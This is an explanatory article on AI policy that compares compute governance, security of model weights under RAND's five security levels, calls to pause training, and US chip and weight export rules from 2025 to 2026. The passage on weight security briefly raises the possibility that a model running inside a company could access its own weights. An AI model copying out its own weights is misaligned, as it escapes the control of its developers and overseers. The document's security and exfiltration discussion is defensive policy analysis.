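# How compute governance differs from securing model weights and from calls to pause AI training

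## Three policies and what each one controls

Compute governance, weight security and a pause on training are three policies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Compute governance covers rules and measures that act on AI chips, data centers or the amount of computing used, to influence who develops AI and how. Weight security covers measures that keep anyone from copying or taking a model's weights without permission. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are stored in a file. A pause is a halt to training AI systems above some level, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. A halt imposed by law or treaty is usually called a "moratorium". Public debate often confuses the three policies, partly because they concern the same few companies and partly because supporters of one tend to rely on another to make it work. A government or company can still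 adopt any of them alone, and they fail in different ways. Most of the differences follow from the stage of a model's development at which each policy acts.

### From chips to a model in use

Building a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, requires data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds skilled people to that list. The paper, whose nineteen authors come from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, makes a detailed case for compute governance and discusses its drawbacks. Compute comes from specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install them by the thousand in data centers, where most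 AI developers rent them.

In a training run, chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's weights as they go. Engineers measure the size of the run by its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and laws and forecasts refer to this total. It matters because more compute has fairly reliably produced better models. By the count Sastry and colleagues use, training compute for notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

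Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, gives the model its basic abilities. Post-training then refines how it performs particular tasks, typically with much less compute. Policies can affect the two stages differently. When the United States restricted Chinese developers' remote use of advanced chips in November 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the limits would have a major impact on the big pretraining runs behind flagship releases. He thought steps against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a more capable one) would be felt sooner because they affect the post-training of releases between the flagships.

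Training produces a weights file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model to get answers or actions, which is called inference. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while a service for the general public takes thousands. Across all users, inference already used most AI compute in 2024, so a rule about chips affects the use of models as well as their training. A pause on training, by contrast, leaves existing models in use.

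### Where each policy acts

Compute governance controls the computing power used to develop AI. It applies to chipmakers, exporters, cloud companies and developers, and the threat it addresses varies from rule to rule. The US chip export controls of October 2022 were aimed at a rival's military, while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was aimed at dangerous models that officials didn't know about. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of training runs above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it didn't require anyone to stop training. This kind of policy fails when restricted chips reach a prohibited buyer, or when somebody builds a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold.

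Weight security protects the trained model. Whoever holds the weights, in practice the developer and its cloud host, must guard them against theft by state hackers, criminal groups or employees. Sastry and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model running inside the company could access its own weights. Weight security does not limit what the company trains. A developer with perfect security could double the size of its models every year and still comply fully. RAND's security levels, which grade protection by the strength of the attacker it can withstand, set no limit on capability either. Theft is hard to detect because copying the weights leaves the original file in place, and the victim may learn of it only when the model appears elsewhere, if at all.

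A pause controls the decision to train. A willing developer can pause without special chips or security measures. The aim is usually to avoid harm from the next model itself, or from releasing it into a society that isn't ready. Sastry and colleagues list the arguments people have offered for a pause: AI may be advancing faster than safety and security measures, society may not be prepared to integrate it, and leading developers may be too poorly defended to keep their models from terrorists or hostile states. The objections they list are "extremely high opportunity costs" and competition, since rivals need not match a halt by one company or one group of countries. A rule that binds everybody would solve the competition problem, but they see reason to doubt that rival blocs would agree to one. A pause fails when someone starts or resumes a training run above the agreed level. Pacing is a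 milder policy that deliberately slows frontier development without stopping it.

The third argument for a pause overlaps with weight security. If someone wants to stop training because the weights are poorly secured, better security would remove their reason for a pause. It would not help someone who fears what the model will do even if only its developer has it. Compute governance also overlaps with the other two policies. Several frontier AI laws use a compute threshold to decide which companies must protect their weights, and some advocates of a pause would enforce it by tracking chips.

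### A training run and a copy, in numbers

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold in Biden's order, on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as the top speed of one chip, and assume that the run achieves 40% of it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. (Both are round numbers chosen for the example.) The cluster then performs

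100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

and the run takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. Sastry and colleagues put the draw of an eight-chip H100 machine at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate the cluster needs about 128 megawatts day and night, before networking, storage and cooling.

If the trained model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Training took almost 8,000 times as long. A thief also needs only a small fraction of the original cluster. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the whole file, which is one chip for every 4,000 used in training.

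Each policy changes a different number in this example. A chip rule that halves the developer's supply of H100s stretches the run to about 290 days, and even a full-size run gives a regulator months to notice and intervene. Chip rules do much less about a stolen copy. They can keep the thief from serving millions of users, but it is hard to stop anyone from getting 25 chips. Weight security can lengthen the 27 minutes needed to copy the weights. If the developer's network lets out only 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of the original rate, copying takes eighteen and a half days, which gives someone a chance to catch it. A pause called on day 60 prevents the remaining 85 days of computing, but it leaves a partly trained model whose weights can be stolen, so the developer still needs weight security.

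The arithmetic makes compute governance look a little stronger than it is. Newer chips can do the same training run faster or in smaller numbers, and better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. A figure like 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore becomes less meaningful over time, and Sastry and colleagues concede that regulators would have to keep adjusting their thresholds. Copying a model's weights doesn't get harder for a thief over time unless defenders make it harder.

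### Why chips are easier to govern than weights

Sastry and colleagues explain the contrast by four properties that make compute governable: regulators can detect it, owners can exclude others from it, anyone can quantify it, and a concentrated supply chain produces it. They then rate the other inputs to AI, and the trained model, on the same four. Their ratings for compute and for the model are these:

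| Property | Compute | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | High |

The clearest difference is that large computing clusters are much easier to detect than model weights. A cluster like the one above needs a large building, cooling and about as much power as a town, and one estimate that the paper cites found only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts in the world in 2023. Satellite images show most such sites, but an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and an image of the roof doesn't reveal whether the machines inside are training an AI model. Two terabytes of weights fit on a drive that a person can carry, and a few dozen chips running a copy look much like any other small server room.

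Excludability depends on physical possession. Whoever has a chip can unplug it or cut its network connection, and while one user occupies it, nobody else can use the same capacity. An intruder who hijacks a cluster loses access once discovered. But any number of people can hold a weight file at once, and expelling an intruder does not bring back the copy they took. The "medium" in the table seems right as an average, since a developer can exclude almost everyone while the weights stay on its own machines but almost no one after they leave. Releasing an open-weight model has the same effect as theft on excludability, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot take them back.

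Regulators can quantify chips mostly by counting them and reading their specifications (operations per second, memory, the speed of the links between them). Weights are harder to quantify. A weights file has an exact size in bytes, but that size is a poor guide to what the model can do, and nothing records how many copies exist. Regulators who want a single number for a model's power tend to use the compute that trained it, which Sastry and colleagues themselves describe as only a high-level proxy for capability.

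Supply chain concentration is the one property that favors weight security, because weights score as high on it as chips do. According to the paper, TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors. Frontier models likewise came from a few tens of organizations at most, so a government that wants weights guarded has few companies to deal with. This advantage lasts only as long as the files stay with those companies, whereas a chip factory remains hard to build even after someone steals a chip's design.

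Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for governing development as well as use. If officials cannot find every copy of a model, they cannot rely on policing how people use it, but they can see the large amount of equipment needed to train it. This argument is persuasive for models that need frontier amounts of compute, but weaker for dangerous specialized models that need little, such as some built for biology or military use. Sastry and colleagues list these models among the limits of their approach.

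### Compute policy can speed development up

Sastry and colleagues divide compute governance into three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. None of them inherently slows AI development or speeds it up.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Cloud companies could report very large customers, and chip sellers could record each transfer in an international registry. Data-center operators could tell training from inference without reading anyone's data, because a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage. This part of compute governance can work against security, because a regulator that collects details of every frontier training run holds information that spies would want. The paper warns that mandatory reporting could undermine its own purpose in this way.

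Allocation means changing who gets compute, and most of what governments had done to change this by 2024 was meant to speed up AI development. The United States and the European Union subsidized chip factories, and they and Britain set up public computing resources for researchers. President Trump continued in that direction with his Genesis order, which directed the Department of Energy to identify supercomputers and cloud systems that could support AI-driven science, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*.

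Governments can also use compute governance to slow AI development. One option in the paper is a yearly quota on chip production, which would raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute, and discourage new factories. Another is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most advanced chips at market price and release them in steps, perhaps after a review every six months. They might fill only half of the orders if AI seemed to be moving too fast. Developers would keep the chips they already had, so the reserve would slow development rather than pause it. The paper raises concerns about giving anyone such power and notes that stored chips lose value as better ones come out.

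Finally, enforcement means using compute to ensure that rules are followed. Chips could have physical limits on how many of them link together, or a risky training run could require the consent of several parties before it starts. Many of these ideas still need basic research. The paper says its authors disagree widely about which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. It also reports that outside critics expect licenses for large-scale compute to entrench the biggest companies and invite regulatory capture. Privacy concerns grow as the rules cover smaller users, so the paper proposes excluding small-scale computing altogether.

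### "Moratorium" and "super intelligence"

The word "moratorium" causes avoidable confusion in this debate because it has had three meanings. In open letters and treaty drafts, it means a halt to training. In state legislatures and county boards, it generally means a halt to building data centers, which leaves developers free to train on the machines they have. In Washington, it has also meant a federal bar on state AI laws. The December 2025 order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) belongs to the same dispute. People who want AI to develop faster are among the natural supporters of a bar on state laws. This last meaning can be set aside because such a bar restricts legislators and has no bearing on chips, weights or training runs.

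The term "super intelligence" became a problem on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, and that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, existing statutes and regulations keep the old wording, so official documents now use both terms.

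The new usage already appears in export control. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Earlier rules called these chips AI chips.

Researchers and campaigners use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a so far hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities in essentially every intellectual field. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the development of superintelligence in this sense, with penalties on the level of those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. If the bill used the executive order's definition, the ban would also cover email spam filters.

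## RAND's security levels: protecting weights against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit American research organization RAND, sets out the usual scale for weight security. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from hobbyists to the best intelligence services in the world. For each level, the report lists the measures that experts thought a company would need to keep a frontier model's weights from that kind of attacker. It does not specify which level a given model needs.

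### Why RAND singled out the weights

An AI company has other secrets worth stealing, including its training data, its source code and the architecture of its models (their structure before training). RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they are so valuable to a thief. They contain the result of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. Reported training costs alone were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model from scratch requires all of those inputs, but a thief who has the weights file needs only the architecture, which the file itself may reveal, and enough compute for inference. In 2024 RAND put the price of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words and parts of words). The thief can also ignore the developer's usage rules, and the developer can't see how the copy is used.

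Weights are also easier to defend than most of a company's secrets, because nobody can memorize two terabytes and very few people need to read the raw file, even though millions may use the model. A transfer that large is also fairly easy to notice while the file is still on the company's network. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. For open-weight models, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies, since anyone can download the file.

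### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by what they can bring to a single operation and calls the classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel about trade secrets, use the same definitions. The figures are rough upper limits:

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
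|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | State-backed group on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

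An insider, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, belongs to OC3 despite having far less money and technical skill than a crime syndicate, because insiders already have access and defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate. Leading states can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The budgets probably make states look weaker than they are, since a state that already owns the tools and infrastructure pays little extra to use them on one more target.

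A company at SL1 should be able to stop OC1, a company at SL2 should be able to stop OC2, and so on. RAND is less confident about the higher levels. It defines SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

To decide which measures belong at which level, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six people from national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. They assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attacker had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company can be well defended against criminals and still have gaps it has never considered.

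### What each level requires

At SL1 a company keeps the weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, encrypts them, gives access only to the groups of employees who need it, and logs that access. Staff log in with more than a password, and the IT team installs software updates within about two weeks. Companies get much of this by buying modern commercial products. RAND considers SL1 sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

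SL2 mostly requires a company to apply ordinary good security practice without gaps. The company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and protects the encryption keys with a key management system. It may keep several copies of the weights on its internal network, but it must either block copies that break its rules or search for them regularly. An accredited outside firm tests the defenses, and a qualified team is on call day and night. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND names them among the biggest risks for a company at this level.

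SL3 restricts the company's own staff mainly to guard against theft by insiders. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that run nothing less secure. Nobody can read the file directly, including the researchers who work with the model. People use the model through a narrow interface that makes copying the weights difficult. Customers send text and get text back. For researchers who need to adjust the model, RAND suggests an interface that passes results out and training signals in without exposing the weights. Some sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, automated systems monitor for unusual behavior, and the company keeps two independent layers of security in case one fails.

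At SL4 the company no longer relies on software alone for its most important protections. It isolates the storage that holds the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It also adopts confidential computing, in which hardware keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. The company also increases its independent security layers to four, vets its investors, and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

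A limit on outgoing data can be very effective because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose, in round numbers, that one copy of a two-terabyte model produces 2,000 tokens per second for all its users together, and that each token takes up four bytes of text. The copy then sends out 64,000 bits per second. If hardware holds it to that rate, sending out the 16 trillion bits of its weights would take 250 million seconds, or almost eight years. But a large service runs hundreds of copies. If 300 of them share one combined limit that is 300 times as high, the time falls to less than ten days, so the placement of the limit matters a great deal.

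RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought it would do little for security and badly hurt legitimate work. They may have had different kinds of work in mind. A chat service sends out little besides text, while researchers often move far more data between machines.

SL5 requires the weights to be completely isolated, except for the copies that serve customers. They sit on a network with no outside connection, in rooms where everyone works under supervision. Protection must match US government requirements for Top Secret compartmented information. There are eight independent layers of security, hardware and software come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, and security takes priority even when an important service is down. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5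 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. The hardest problem was protecting the customer-facing copies, which need some connection to the internet. RAND recommended developing special hardware for them.

To close that gap, Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach SL5, the top level. Nevo, who led the RAND study, warns that AI models will make less-resourced attackers stronger. If he is right, a company that doesn't improve its security could fall to a lower level, because levels depend on which attackers a company can keep out. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group developing an SL5 standard while trying to preserve productivity and national competitiveness. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI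 Security*, in May 2026, but a working data center that meets it is still some way off.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and wanted small changes to SL3, but they disagreed on basic questions about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND published roughly the middle of these opinions and said that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

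### Company claims and known leaks

Most public information about security at frontier developers comes from the developers. The 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies for severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These policies include information security among their measures for reducing risk. In 2024 RAND observed that such policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet have concrete plans for withstanding them. RAND's levels were meant to fill that gap. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, also documents security practices, but its *Issue Brief* draws on member companies' publications and discussions with their security staff, so it isn't an independent check either.

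Outsiders therefore can't easily tell where a particular company stood on the scale in 2025 or 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures of the kind the lower levels require. This is a cautious guess by well-informed researchers, and it doesn't extend to SL4 or SL5. Some of the secrecy is justified, since publishing the details of a company's defenses would help attackers. The question can be difficult even with full access, because RAND says that judging whether a real system meets a given level is challenging and sometimes controversial.

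In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the French company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. These cases are little guide to how often states steal weights, because most operations by skilled, persistent attackers run for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A long period without a confirmed theft would therefore be weak evidence that the weights are safe.

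### How much compute a thief needs

The 25 chips in the earlier example can hold a stolen two-terabyte model, but they leave no memory for the conversations in progress. Four standard machines with eight chips each provide 2.56 terabytes, which leaves 560 gigabytes for conversations. The machines draw about 41 kilowatts and fit easily into an ordinary server room. A thief who accepts some loss of quality can fit the model on 13 chips by storing each weight in one byte instead of two.

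The numbers change when the thief wants to use the model on a large scale. Suppose again that one copy on 32 chips produces 2,000 tokens per second. If an AI agent working without a break uses 25 tokens per second, the copy supports 80 agents at once. The thief's needs then grow in proportion:

| Use of the stolen model | Copies | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 agents | 1 | 32 | 41 kilowatts |
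| 10,000 agents | 125 | 4,000 | 5.1 megawatts |
| 100,000 agents | 1,250 | 40,000 | 51 megawatts |

A public service with ten million users, each receiving 5,000 tokens a day, would similarly need about 290 copies, or 9,300 chips, even if requests were spread evenly over day and night. These are estimates for an imaginary model. A more efficient design could reduce them several times over, but running a thousand copies would still take far more chips than running one.

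Chip controls therefore limit what a thief can do with stolen weights but do nothing to prevent the theft. How much they help depends on the harm. A foreign company that wants to sell the model to the public, or a state that wants to automate a large part of its research, needs thousands of chips and may not be able to get them. A small group that wants help with one weapon or one cyberattack may need to run only a single copy. The controls are almost useless against such a group, so the weights have to be secure from the start.

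If thieves copy a model's weights even once, the security protecting that model has failed completely. An export control on chips still works in part if smugglers get 1,000 chips past it, because the other chips stay where they are.

### Who could require better security

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, asked how the United States might get AI developers to protect their systems better. They looked at seven existing security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and described four options for AI. Their ratings are judgments from this evidence and not measurements:

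| Approach | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

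The government option would need a new law and a new institute within the Department of Commerce. Inspectors would visit developers, and government teams would try to break into their systems to find weaknesses before thieves do. Penalties could go as far as suspending a company's operations, so in an extreme case a security rule might also stop training. The federal-use option relies on the government's power as a customer, so a developer that finds the requirements too strict can give up its contracts. Under the industry option, companies would join a certification program voluntarily, but members would have to follow its rules, and a public registry would list those that had passed. Under self-regulation, the government would share intelligence, help write standards and give companies access to its testing and staff-vetting programs.

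The best option depends mainly on how dangerous frontier models are. Mitch and colleagues think that government-led rules may be justified if these models could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements make more sense if the risk is modest. They also warn that strict requirements could shut out small firms and weaken American competitiveness. But the two voluntary options seem poorly suited to preventing theft by a leading state, because that level of protection is expensive and a company that pays for it alone is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't.

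In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for moving beyond transparency laws to binding regulation modeled on aviation safety. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards for their weights, regularly try to break into their own systems, and cooperate with the government against "major threat actors".

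Amodei doesn't say which security level the law should require, though that choice would affect the cost of compliance the most. His plan would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, but not stop anyone from training one. Several frontier AI laws already combine a compute threshold with a security standard, as his plan does. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would have to obey these rules, but it could afford them more easily than a smaller competitor could.

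### Cost, secrecy and ideas that leak

The most common objection is that high security slows research. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. RAND proposes the narrow interface from SL3, which lets many people use and even adjust a model without being able to copy it. This solves only part of the problem, because isolated networks and supervised rooms are inconvenient with any interface. In the 2026 study, the experts mostly agreed that strong measures were costly and might be needed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organization.

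RAND also expected some SL5 measures to take years, because they involve redesigning data centers. A developer that expects its next model to be far too dangerous for its defenses may have to accept the risk or wait. Supporters of higher levels reply that companies can spread the work out by finishing the cheap measures first and starting early on those that take longest, such as new buildings and staff vetting.

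Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what a company is building. A text-only interface is enough for many safety tests, but independent researchers need more access to study a model's internal workings. The measures for protecting ideas go further. At the fourth level, they include reviews of employees' publications and rules about where employees travel, which could also discourage someone from speaking up about a dangerous project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do include protected channels for whistleblowers from the second level up, and government inspectors of the kind Mitch and colleagues describe could see things that the public can't. Neither fully replaces open research, and a company that wants both high security and outside scrutiny will have to set up special access for outsiders it trusts.

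The last objection is that rivals can gain a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. They can distill the model by training on its answers, and they can also learn how the developer built it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights may be in code, in documents, on a screen and in the memory of everyone who worked on them. Some of the most valuable are short enough to slip out in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such insights, most of which also apply to weights, and their main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. At the highest security level, they suggest travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, which few researchers would accept for an ordinary job.

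These ideas reduce the compute a rival needs. From 2012 to 2023, the compute required for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. If that trend continued, matching a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take an eighth as much compute two years later, or 6.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training run that once occupied 100,000 chips for 145 days would then need 12,500 of the same chips for the same time. Guarding the weights keeps rivals from getting the model immediately and for free, but it can't stop them from building an equally good one later.

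A thief can use stolen weights at once, on a few dozen chips. A thief who steals a training method still has to train a model, which takes a large cluster, data and skilled engineers. Chip controls are therefore much more useful against the theft of training methods than against the theft of weights. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without enough compute can sell the method to someone who has enough.

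## US export rules, 2025 to 2026: chips and weights controlled together, then chips alone

From January 2025 to November 2026, US export regulations listed the weights of the most powerful AI models alongside the chips that train them. The government never enforced the control on weights and has repealed it. The controls on chips remain, though the Trump administration has loosened some and tightened others. None of these rules has limited what an American company may train in the United States.

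### Chip quotas for most of the world

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022 with limits on even small shipments to China. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to large shipments almost anywhere. The bureau reported that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. It also worried that the next generation of models, built with large clusters, might help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks.

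The rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that sorted the world into three groups. Companies from eighteen allied countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips there without a license if they certified certain things, such as that they would not rent outsiders enough computing to train a frontier model. The existing near-ban remained for the "listed countries", which were Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All other countries, including India, Poland and Brazil, got quotas.

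The bureau set the quotas in TPP, or total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules. TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing a quota by 15,800 gives its size in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips by their performance relative to the H100. The last column below shows how long that many chips would need for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example, again at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each:

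| Quota for the middle group | Million TPP | H100-equivalents | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's small orders, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 23 years |
| All ordinary licenses for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 290 days |
| One approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 1 year |
| One approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 45 days |

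A country could double its total by giving the United States suitable security assurances. Data center operators could also apply for approval. Those approved received a separate quota that grew over time, in return for making security commitments and undergoing a thorough government review. The bureau set these quotas about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. An approved operator in Brazil could therefore have trained very powerful models about a year after the leaders.

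The rule also limited where large cloud companies could build. A company from the allied group could get a single approval for data centers around the world if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power within that group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

### Why the rule covered weights as well

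The bureau added model weights to the controls because exporting them would undermine the limits on chips. A country that can't buy the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model could still use one if someone sent it the weights. In the earlier example, 25 chips can hold a model that took 100,000 to train. The bureau also pointed out that anyone with the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons.

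The rule therefore created category 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. The bureau used training compute as a proxy for capability, and it chose 10²⁶ because companies already stored the weights of models trained with less compute worldwide. It would review license applications for destinations outside the allied group with a presumption of denial, because a single leak would defeat the control.

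Category 4E091 also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A developer in Dubai that trained a model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to another country. But the Bureau of Industry and Security put no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so customers could still get answers from a model whose weights they weren't allowed to have.

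Companies from the allied group could store their weights without a license anywhere except in the listed countries, provided the storage sites met specified security requirements. They had until January 2026 to comply. The rule thus imposed weight security through export law, and an export that broke the condition would have been illegal. The condition covered only copies that left the country, so a developer could keep its weights on a badly protected server in California without breaking the rule.

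The rule exempted open-weight models. The bureau doesn't normally require licenses for published information, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for now. For instance, small research groups use open-weight models to study safety, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them. The government promised to keep watching the risks.

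The exemption for open-weight models also weakened the control on closed ones. The bureau would not control a closed model that was less powerful than the best open one, because a thief or a hostile government would have no reason to want it. The effective threshold would therefore rise whenever the best open-weight model improved. If any company published a model as good as the best American models, 4E091 would cover almost nothing. A developer could also legally publish its weights for everyone, including the Chinese military, but would need a license to send them privately to one customer in Brazil. That is hard to defend on security grounds, but controlling publication would have been a much bigger step, and the debate over open weights was far from settled.

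### No enforcement, then more sales to China

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status, according to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks. Alongside the announcement, the bureau warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew their chips or cloud services would be used to train Chinese models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

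Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the decision was not a formal repeal. Category 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, but nobody enforced it.

In January 2026 the administration made it easier to sell chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse these sales, but it now decides case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. The sales must not delay American customers' orders, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and no military user may get access. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in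 the United States.

That last limit can allow large exports. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers (an invented figure), it could apply to send 500,000 to China. A single developer with all of those chips could do the example run in 29 days. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the policy in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), arguing that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." On this view, Chinese developers depending on American chips is better than their building up a rival industry. Critics can answer that the same chips train models that compete with American ones, an argument the bureau itself had made a year earlier.

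The January rule also restricts model weights. If the Chinese buyer rents out the chips as a cloud service, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the license application, unless the bureau agrees. Barred military users also may not get remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. This condition controls where Chinese weights go, whereas Category 4E091 was mainly meant to keep American weights out of China. The condition will be hard to enforce, and it is unclear how it applies to a Chinese developer that rents H200s and publishes its weights, because it has no exemption for open-weight models.

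### Chinese companies outside China

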